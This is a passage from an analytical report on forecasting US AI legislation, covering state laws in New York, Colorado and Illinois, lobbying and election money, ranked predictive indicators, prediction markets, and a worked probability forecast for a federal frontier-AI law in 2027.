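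Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after a compromise. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote her objection that the original would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and gained a new office to oversee developers, funded by fees on them. They gave up the ban on releasing unsafe models and the coverage of "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, and the maximum fines fell by 90 percent.

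Both sides welcomed the result. Gounardes called it "the strongest law in the country", and the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) praised Hochul for following California's law.

Money may have helped weaken the bill, but California's SB 53 is another possible explanation. By December, the largest developers were already going to have to follow that law in California, and Hochul avoided conflicting rules by using its text. The lobbying contracts were public in time to support a forecast that she would weaken the bill, but they did not indicate which parts would survive.

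### Colorado's AI law

In 2024, Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive AI law. It would have required companies to assess "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, and to prevent them from discriminating. Governor Jared Polis signed it but wanted changes from the start. Technology companies and business groups wanted changes too, while labor organizations defended the law.

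Opponents needed three attempts to replace it:

- In the spring of 2025, a Senate committee voted 5 to 2 to postpone a rewrite indefinitely, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025).
- In August 2025, a special session produced four competing bills and attracted more than 150 lobbyists, but a deal collapsed, as Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* recounts. Legislators only delayed the law, from February to June 2026.
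- In May 2026, the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May.

The new law applies to automated systems used in important decisions and takes effect in January 2027. Companies must tell people when they use such a system, and people can appeal the result. The law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

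Money would have been a bad guide to the timing of the rewrite. The 150 lobbyists in August suggested that one was coming, but it came nine months later, "with bipartisan support and little fanfare" (Wilson, 2026, *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year*). By then a task force had negotiated a compromise that the sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, said "everyone can live with". Rodriguez had also sponsored the 2024 law, so his support for replacing it was probably a better sign than the number of lobbyists.

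Statewide lobbying totals were no more useful as predictors. Lobbying spending in Colorado reached a record $69.6 million in the 2023–2024 fiscal year, more than double the figure a decade earlier (Bzdek, 2025, *The big winner of the special session*). In that same fiscal year, the legislature passed the AI law that the industry disliked.

Legal pressure may also have helped. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the 2024 law, and the legislature replaced it before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

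### Illinois and the threat of super PACs

Illinois went further than California and New York in 2026. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risks and to have independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Neither California's SB 53 nor the final version of New York's RAISE Act requires audits. The Illinois legislature passed the bill in May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, despite President Trump's order against state AI rules. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes Pritzker as saying that many in Washington are "captive to special interests".

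The Illinois law makes the earlier compromises look less like lasting victories for the industry, because other states can copy a weakened law and then add to it. A forecaster who concluded from the removal of audits in New York that they couldn't pass anywhere would have been proved wrong within months.

Fear of super PACs could also have affected state bills. Chenoweth reports that AI groups had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million on federal races by mid-August 2026. That left a large sum that legislators might have worried about. Representative Javier Mabrey, a Colorado Democrat, said politicians around the country avoid discussing AI regulation "out of fear that big tech donors would get involved", according to AM 1460 The Answer's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*.

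It is hard to name a state AI bill that this money clearly stopped, although Mabrey may be right. The RAISE Act became law after Leading the Future targeted its sponsor, and Illinois passed a stricter law during the election campaign.

### When a bill passes but loses its contents

SB 53, the RAISE Act and Colorado's bill all became law in some form, so a pass-or-fail forecast would count them as the same outcome and leave out most of what companies gained.

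The industry was probably the better-funded side in six of the decisions above: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the three attempts to change Colorado's law. It got the formal result it wanted in only two, the veto of SB 1047 and the 2026 replacement of Colorado's law. If a weaker text or a delay also counts as a success, it succeeded in every case except Colorado's failed rewrite in the spring of 2025.

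This doesn't show that money predicts whether a bill will be weakened. Legislators amend most important bills, including those that no company opposes, so "the bill will get weaker" may be a good forecast regardless of spending. To test whether spending data improves that forecast, researchers would have to compare how much text opposed and unopposed bills lose.

A bill that has been weakened can also fail. KQED's *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reports that in 2024 a California Senate committee narrowed Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill against discriminatory AI to cover only employment, and she withdrew it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had lobbied against the original bill.

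### Wording a better question

A forecast question can capture weakening if it lists the provisions that matter and names the version of the bill they come from. For the RAISE Act, the question could have listed five provisions of the version passed in June 2025:

1. Developers must publish safety plans.
2. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours.
3. They may not release models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
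4. Fines can reach $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.
5. The law covers distilled models.

It would then require a probability for each of three outcomes on 1 July 2026: no law, a law with three or fewer of these provisions, or a law with at least four. The final RAISE Act kept the first two provisions, so the second outcome would have been correct.

If two forecasters had each given the bill a 95 percent chance of becoming law, both would have received an excellent Brier score of 0.0025 on a pass-or-fail question. The table shows how they might have answered the three-part question. That question's score adds the squared errors for all three outcomes, so it can range from 0 to 2.

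| Forecaster | No law | Weakened law | Law mostly intact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects weakening | 5% | 75% | 20% | 0.105 |
| Expects little change | 5% | 15% | 80% | 1.365 |

The question's closing date matters as much as its list of provisions. Hochul signed the original text in December 2025 and a separate bill containing the chapter amendments in 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). If the question had closed on 31 December and relied on the signed text, all five provisions would have counted as intact, even though everyone involved knew that three of them would be removed.

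Counting provisions treats them as equally important, which they rarely are. Forecasters could instead ask whether the most important duty will be in force on a given date. For Colorado, they might have asked, "On 1 July 2026, will state law require companies that use high-risk AI to take steps to prevent discrimination?" The answer was no. The answer to whether Colorado would repeal its AI law in 2025 was also no, but someone who asked only that might have concluded that the law was safe.

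## Which indicators should a forecaster of AI legislation watch?

A forecaster of AI legislation should watch committee votes, leaders' schedules and the President's position on the bill before looking at lobbying or campaign money. These signs are public and easy to check, and there is stronger evidence that they predict enactment than there is for lobbying or campaign money. The ranking below is based mainly on the strength of that evidence, then on how early a sign appears and how easy it is to check.

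| Rank | Indicator | Evidence | When it appears | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Committee approval and floor scheduling | Chance of enactment rises from 2–3% to 21–29% once a Senate bill gets past committee | Days to months before a final vote | Very easy |
| 2 | Position of the President or governor | Adoption 18% likely if the President is opposed, 50% if silent, 81% if in favour | Any time, often late | Easy if stated plainly |
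| 3 | Sponsor's party and committee | 12 times the odds of committee consideration for a majority member on the committee | At introduction | Very easy |
| 4 | A place in a must-pass bill | 18% of Senate bills past committee became law this way in 2021–2022 | Mostly summer to December | Means comparing long texts |
| 5 | Organised opposition, and companies changing sides | Opposition strongly predicts which bills reach the agenda in three states | Sometimes before committee action | Takes some searching |
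| 6 | Sponsors from both parties, and a matching bill in the other chamber | Mainly an argument from Senate procedure | At introduction or soon after | Very easy |
| 7 | Public opinion and sudden events | 52% of changes that high-income people strongly favoured took place, against 33% of all changes | Polls early, events without warning | Easy to find, hard to interpret |
| 8 | Lobbying totals | The side that spent more won 52% of the time | Up to 110 days late | Easy to find, hard to interpret |

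The best order of indicators also depends on the bill's age. For a bill that was just introduced, the sponsor is the most useful indicator because there is usually no other evidence yet.

### Committee votes and the calendar

Committee approval multiplies a Senate bill's odds of becoming law by about 16, and anyone can look up the vote on the day it happens.

Approval is a weaker sign that a bill will pass when little time remains, as was the case for the 11 AI bills still waiting for a House vote in mid-September 2026. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying.

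The leaders' floor schedule is more reliable but often gives only a few days' warning. Leaders' statements about their priorities come months earlier, but a promise to act on AI is easy to make and deserves much less weight than a scheduled vote.

### The President's position

The best evidence on the President's public positions comes from McKay and Webb (2018), *Presidential Position-Taking, Presidential Success, and Interest Group Activity*. They used interviews that other researchers had conducted in 1983 and 1984 with 776 Washington lobbyists about policy proposals on agriculture, energy, health and labor. For each of 77 proposals, McKay and Webb counted the lobbyists on each side, looked up whether the President had taken a public position, and checked whether Congress or an agency had adopted the proposal.

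The study's model estimates an 18 percent chance of adoption when the President opposed a proposal, 50 percent when he was silent and 81 percent when he supported it. Once the model included his position, neither the number of lobbyists in favour nor the number against had a statistically significant effect. Both estimates were in the expected direction, and 77 proposals are too few to rule out a modest effect, so the study doesn't show that lobbying didn't matter.

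The 50 percent figure is far too high for an ordinary bill, because the original researchers took their proposals from *Congressional Quarterly* and the *New York Times*, which cover issues that have already attracted attention. A forecaster should use the ratios between the figures instead. The President's support multiplies a proposal's odds by about 4.3, and his opposition divides them by about 4.6. The two factors are nearly equal partly because the model scored his position as −1, 0 or 1. That scoring assumes that opposition hurts about as much as support helps, which the study can't confirm.

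Presidents may also prefer to back proposals that were going to pass anyway. That would weaken the case that presidential support causes adoption, though a forecaster could still use a President's position if it came early enough. McKay and Webb cite some earlier research that found presidential support does little by itself, and their own results suggest that it helps more when the President is popular.

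The study also found that after the President took a position on an issue, about 20 more lobbyists worked on it, an increase of 57 percent, and they joined both sides. A forecaster who saw only this increase could tell that the issue had become prominent, but not whether the President supported or opposed it.

The number of recent congressional hearings in the same policy area did not significantly predict adoption either. Democrats plan to call AI executives to testify in 2027, and a forecaster who raised the odds after every hearing would probably set them far too high.

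Support from other senior officials may also be informative, but the estimates conflict. Mahoney and Baumgartner, citing the published book on the 98 lobbying issues, write that the side with more high-level officials won 78 percent of the time, while the side with more PAC money won 50 percent. In the comparison of resources given earlier, from the same project, the side with more high-level allies won only 45 percent of the time, on 31 issues. The two counts presumably define these allies differently, so neither is safe to use as a likelihood ratio.

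Mahoney and Baumgartner offer a good reason to notice when an official takes the lead on an issue. Officials have little time, so they choose efforts they think can win. They are drawn to sides that already have extensive resources and support from other prominent officials, and they avoid issues with extreme partisan conflict or too much news coverage.

Presidential statements are most useful when they address the text of a specific bill. Before many floor votes, the White House publishes a Statement of Administration Policy, which may say that the president's advisers would recommend a veto. General remarks about winning the AI race are much harder to use in a forecast.

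The evidence about governors comes from individual cases. In California and New York, the governors' stated objections and counteroffers were a better guide to the final AI laws than the money spent to influence them.

### Sponsors and matching bills

In Lorenz's study, the sponsor's party and committee mattered far more than the coalition behind a bill.

The 2026 election changes the outlook for the best-known frontier bill, the FRONTIER Act. Democrats will take control of the House in January, so the same text would have better prospects there if its Democratic cosponsor, Lori Trahan, introduced it instead of its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte.

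Sponsors from both parties matter most in the Senate, because ending debate takes 60 votes. In 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment. A forecaster can infer from Hawley's sponsorship that at least one Republican vote is available, but not whether there are others. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports federal rules of this kind but warns that the dispute over preemption could block them.

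A companion bill is a matching bill introduced in the other chamber. It saves time because both chambers must pass the same text, and it shows that someone in each chamber cares enough to introduce it. These reasons for watching companion bills are not based on a measured effect, so a forecaster should raise the estimated chance of passage only slightly when a bill has one.

### A place in a must-pass bill

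Attaching an AI provision to a must-pass bill is attractive because the provision doesn't need its own floor time, and a President who dislikes it can block it only by vetoing the whole bill.

A provision's stage in the legislative process helps indicate whether it will pass. Talk of adding a provision to the defense bill is weak evidence. Text in one chamber's version is stronger evidence, but negotiators can still remove it, as they did with the GAIN AI Act in 2025. Text in both versions is stronger again, since removing it would mean overriding a choice both chambers have made. A public agreement between the leaders of both chambers, like the one on chip exports in 2026, may be stronger still. There are probably too few AI cases to estimate a probability for each stage.

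The worst sign for a provision is a group of members who would rather hold up the whole bill than accept it, as happened with preemption in 2025.

A veto of a must-pass bill is unlikely but possible. In December 2020, President Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects online platforms from lawsuits. Congress overrode the veto, but the Senate did not vote until 1 January 2021, so a forecast that the bill would become law by the end of 2020 would have been wrong by a day.

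### Opposition and companies that change sides

In Butler and Miller's state data, opposition predicted which bills reached the agenda, but in McKay and Webb's study, the number of opposing lobbyists had no clear effect. That may be because McKay and Webb studied proposals that were already prominent, so opponents had lost their best chance to keep them off the agenda.

When a company changes sides, the timing matters. Anthropic's late shift toward California's SB 1047 would have misled a forecaster who gave it much weight, since the governor vetoed the bill about a month later. Nvidia's chief executive backed new chip export limits only when congressional leaders had largely agreed on them, so his support mostly confirmed what forecasters already knew.

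A better sign would be a company that drops its opposition while it still has a good chance of winning. Even then, a forecaster should read the bill's latest text first, because the company may have changed its position only after getting the bill weakened.

### Public opinion and sudden events

Public support helps a proposal, but less than advocates tend to assume. In Gilens and Page's data, policy changes that high-income people strongly favoured had about 2.2 times the average odds of happening within four years. The ratio for a single year would probably be smaller.

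Pollsters also tend to ask about a general idea, while Congress votes on the text of a bill. People who agree that AI needs rules may disagree about audits, liability or state laws.

Sudden events can matter much more, as the Nvidia scandal did for chip export limits. McKay and Webb found no significant effect of news coverage on adoption, but they measured coverage over the ten years before each proposal, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of a scandal that breaks in November.

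A forecaster can't predict a serious AI accident but can account for the chance of one. Suppose the chance of an accident this year is 15 percent, and a bill has a 15 percent chance of passing without an accident and a 40 percent chance after one. The overall forecast is then 0.85 × 15 + 0.15 × 40, or about 19 percent. If the year passes without an accident, the forecast should fall toward 15 percent.

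### Prediction markets and forecasting sites

Prediction markets are a useful check on a forecast. A contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20 percent. But markets on AI laws are thinly traded, and their rules often exclude laws that most people would call AI regulation.

Forecasting platforms have a very short record on AI legislation. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, forecasters estimated the chance of a binding federal AI law in 2025. Their final forecast was 1 percent, and no such law passed. A similar Robinhood contract, *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, also fell to 1 cent. But forecasting 1 percent in December takes little skill when no suitable bill is close to passing.

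The forecasts from May 2025 are a better test. The RAND crowd gave the law about a 4 percent chance, judging by RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, while the order panel on Kalshi's *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?* showed a price of 45 cents for "yes". The Brier scores are 0.0016 for RAND and 0.2025 for Kalshi. However, this is only one event, and the outcome was just 1.7 times as likely under RAND's forecast as under Kalshi's price (0.96/0.55).

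Much of the gap may have come from the rules. Kalshi's contract covered a bill "regulating AI", and some traders probably expected the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law that month, to count. Robinhood explains that it did not count because it covers publishing intimate images, not the creation, training or use of AI models. RAND had already stated in its question that the act did not directly regulate AI systems.

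The same problem appears in *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money. In October 2025, users gave restrictions on deepfakes of real people a 43 percent chance of becoming law by January 2027, and restrictions on models above a certain size a 13 percent chance. A headline could have reported either number as the odds of "AI legislation."

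#### How little money is behind the prices

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest American platforms, handled about $44 billion in contracts in 2025, according to NCSL's *Prediction Markets A New Frontier*. Sports made up 75 to 90 percent of Kalshi's volume and about half of Polymarket's. Traders had also put more than $1.4 billion into Kalshi's midterm markets by election day (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Kalshi’s midterm trading tops $1.4 billion*).

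Kalshi's contract on AI regulation in 2026 had attracted about $7,100 by early June, with $31 traded in the latest day, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*. Polymarket's contract on an AI safety bill was larger, with 597 traders and $96,465 in total volume. But Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* showed only $13,492 in liquidity, the money available to trade against.

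Prices can move sharply in such a small market. In May, the Polymarket price fell 7 points in a day to 23 cents, while Orrery's *The market moved* listed a volume of $151.51. By early June the price was 9 cents, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. These declines may reflect new information or just a few people selling.

Traders also have little reason to correct a wrong price. Suppose the price is 9 cents and a trader is sure the true chance is 5 percent. Spending the whole $13,492 on "no" at 91 cents would bring an expected profit of about $590 after seven months, less than an expert on Congress could earn in a day of consulting. A bet that large would also move the price, which would reduce the profit.

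#### What would count as a "yes"

The next table shows how three questions about 2026 would treat a law that requires only safety plans and incident reports, much like California's SB 53.

| Question | Forecast | Would that law count? | Would an executive order count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, AI regulation | 17% in early June | Probably not | No |
| Polymarket, AI safety bill | 9% in early June | Probably not | No |
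| Metaculus, AI safety statute or order | 21% in July | Yes | Yes |

Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* reprints Kalshi's rules, which require a law that limits creating, training, using or trading products based on large language models. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* gives the rules of Polymarket's 2025 contract, which require a law that imposes a ban, limits on training or use, or human oversight, and the 2026 version seems to use the same list. Traders who predicted a law making developers publish safety plans could therefore lose their money on both platforms, even though such a law would be a major change in federal policy.

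The Metaculus question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* drew 820 forecasters, far more than the number of traders in the other two markets. It counts any new requirement on a private AI developer or deployer, including risk assessments and incident reports, according to the summary reprinted on Manifold. Its 21 percent probability also covers executive orders, so it can't be used as the probability that Congress will pass a statute.

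Some prediction markets respond sensibly to news. In November 2025, Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* put the chance that Congress would override state AI laws by that date at 38 percent. By March 2026, after negotiators had left preemption out of the defense bill, the chance had fallen to 24 percent. Anyone who followed the defense bill would have known as much without the market.

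### The position in December 2026

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, while Donald Trump remains President. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might win 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. At those totals, if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to end debate. To override a veto with every member voting, it would need 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans.

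Democrats have several proposals. Reuters reports in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) that Trahan will seek independent testing of leading models and a law making clear that companies can be liable for harm their systems cause. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants an independent agency to oversee AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further and called for a pause on advanced AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

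In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver AI safeguards. But Chuck Schumer, who is likely to become Senate majority leader, named the energy costs of data centers as a priority. A bill about electricity prices could use up the time and goodwill that a frontier AI bill would need.

The text is also unsettled. LawAI, a legal research group, called the Obernolte–Trahan draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but opposed passing it as written and recommended narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Democrats may now be able to get both changes, but either could lose Republican votes.

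In polls, Americans favour AI regulation by a wide margin. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent said they don't trust the leaders of AI companies. In a Reuters poll published in October, most voters said the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough.

Observers disagree about how likely any such law is. Reuters calls the odds steep while Trump is in office, because he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that the probability is "much higher than people anticipate". He thinks a crisis could overcome Trump's opposition, and that Democrats could try attaching AI rules to must-pass bills.

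Hashim is the most optimistic. He expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He also thinks companies will soften their opposition and that Trump might sign something that was unthinkable a year ago. But he is more confident that Congress will pass a bill than that Trump will sign it, and a law needs both. His date also seems optimistic, because committees first have to organise, members have to reintroduce their bills, and most laws pass late in a Congress.

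### A worked forecast for 2027

This example uses the question "Between 5 December 2026 and 31 December 2027, will the President sign a federal law that places binding duties on developers of the most capable AI models?" A good test of "binding", suggested by RAND's rules, is whether the law sets mandatory standards, prohibits uses or creates a compliance system with enforcement. Funding, studies and voluntary guidelines don't count, and chip export limits count only if they also impose duties on developers.

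**All the probabilities and ratios in this forecast are illustrative.** Several rest on judgment, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

The study of 98 lobbying issues is a better starting point than the 2 percent rate for a single bill, because any suitable law would count. Policy changed significantly on 17 of those issues (17 percent) within two years. If the chance was the same in each year, the yearly rate was 1 − √0.83, or about 9 percent.

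Congress's own record leads to a similar estimate. Congress passed no general law on frontier developers in the four years from 2023 to 2026. A common rule for events that haven't happened yet adds half a success and half a failure to the record, which gives a starting forecast of 0.5/5, or 10 percent a year (odds of 0.11).

| Information | Multiply the odds by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 10% |
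| Democrats control the schedule, and leading members want such a law | 4 | 31% |
| The President has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules | 0.4 | 15% |
| Strong public concern, and signs of softer company opposition | 1.5 | 21% |
| Dispute over preemption, and a deadline in the first session | 0.7 | 16% |
| Reported AI lobbying has risen sharply | 1.1 | 17% |

The ratio of 4 for Democratic control is the least certain. Lorenz's ratio of 12 concerns a sponsor's chance of getting a bill past one committee, so the effect on enactment should be smaller. McKay and Webb's results would give a ratio of about 0.2 for presidential opposition. The table uses 0.4 because Trump has rejected the general idea rather than a particular bill, and because the base rate already includes some issues where the administration was opposed.

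The ratio for public opinion is below the 2.2 from Gilens and Page's data because this forecast covers one year instead of four. The same ratio also has to cover the companies' change of tone. Companies may be softening their tone because voters are worried, so multiplying by a separate ratio for each would count some of the same information twice.

#### Where the lobbying data enters

Lobbying comes last because the earlier rows already include most of the information it might add. Companies hire lobbyists when a new majority plans to regulate them, and the new majority is already in the forecast. Much of the recent rise in lobbying also comes from the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, or from disputes over chips and government contracts. A ratio of 1.1 therefore gives lobbying fairly generous weight.

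The lobbying data raise the forecast from 15.7 to 17.0 percent. Any ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 would keep it between 13 and 18 percent. The ratio of 3 from the earlier example, which ignored what the forecaster already knew, would raise it to 36 percent. Double counting could therefore distort this forecast much more than leaving out the lobbying data would.

If the updated forecast is correct, the expected improvement in the Brier score is only the square of the change in probability, here 0.013², or about 0.0002.

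More detailed lobbying data could help somewhat more. The first reports on lobbying in the new Congress are due on 20 April 2027. If they show 30 organisations from six industries naming the same frontier bill before any committee has scheduled it, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 might be reasonable, which would raise the forecast from 16 to 22 percent. If letters to Congress showed that most of those organisations opposed the bill, a ratio of 0.6 would instead lower the forecast from 16 to 10 percent.

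The President could change the forecast far more. If Trump endorsed a particular bill with binding duties, the forecaster could replace the 0.4 with 4, close to McKay and Webb's ratio for support, which would raise the final figure from 17 to 67 percent. A veto threat against the leading bill might justify 0.2, which would lower it to 9 percent. The base rate also matters a lot. With the original 0.4, a base rate of 5 percent gives a final figure of 9 percent, and a base rate of 20 percent gives 32 percent.

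#### Checking the answer by stages

A forecaster can also estimate a bill's chances at each stage. Suppose the House has an 80 percent chance of passing a suitable bill in time. If it does, the Senate has a 40 percent chance of passing the same text, and if both pass it, Trump has a 40 percent chance of signing it by the deadline. That last figure is higher than an estimate based on his record alone, because a bill with 60 Senate votes would have some Republican support. The chance of a separate law is then 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 12.8 percent.

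Binding duties could also pass as part of the defense bill or another must-pass bill. If no separate bill succeeds, there might be an 8 percent chance that a must-pass bill includes them, and a 60 percent chance that the President then signs it before the year ends. That adds 0.872 × 0.08 × 0.6, or 4.2 percentage points, for a total of 17 percent.

The match with the first method is only weak confirmation, because both methods rely on the same judgments about Trump and the Senate. Metaculus (2025) offers a more independent comparison. In August 2025, its forecasters gave a 35 percent chance that a law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. If that chance is spread evenly over time, it comes to about 13 percent for the period of this forecast. This estimate includes executive orders, which biases it upward for this question, but it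 predates the Democrats' victory, which biases it downward.

A forecaster should assign a lower probability to a narrower question. In Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025), 18 forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that the government would be able to block the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. A law could require safety plans and audits without giving the government that power, so a forecaster who expects a testing law in 2027 should read its text before predicting a veto over new models.
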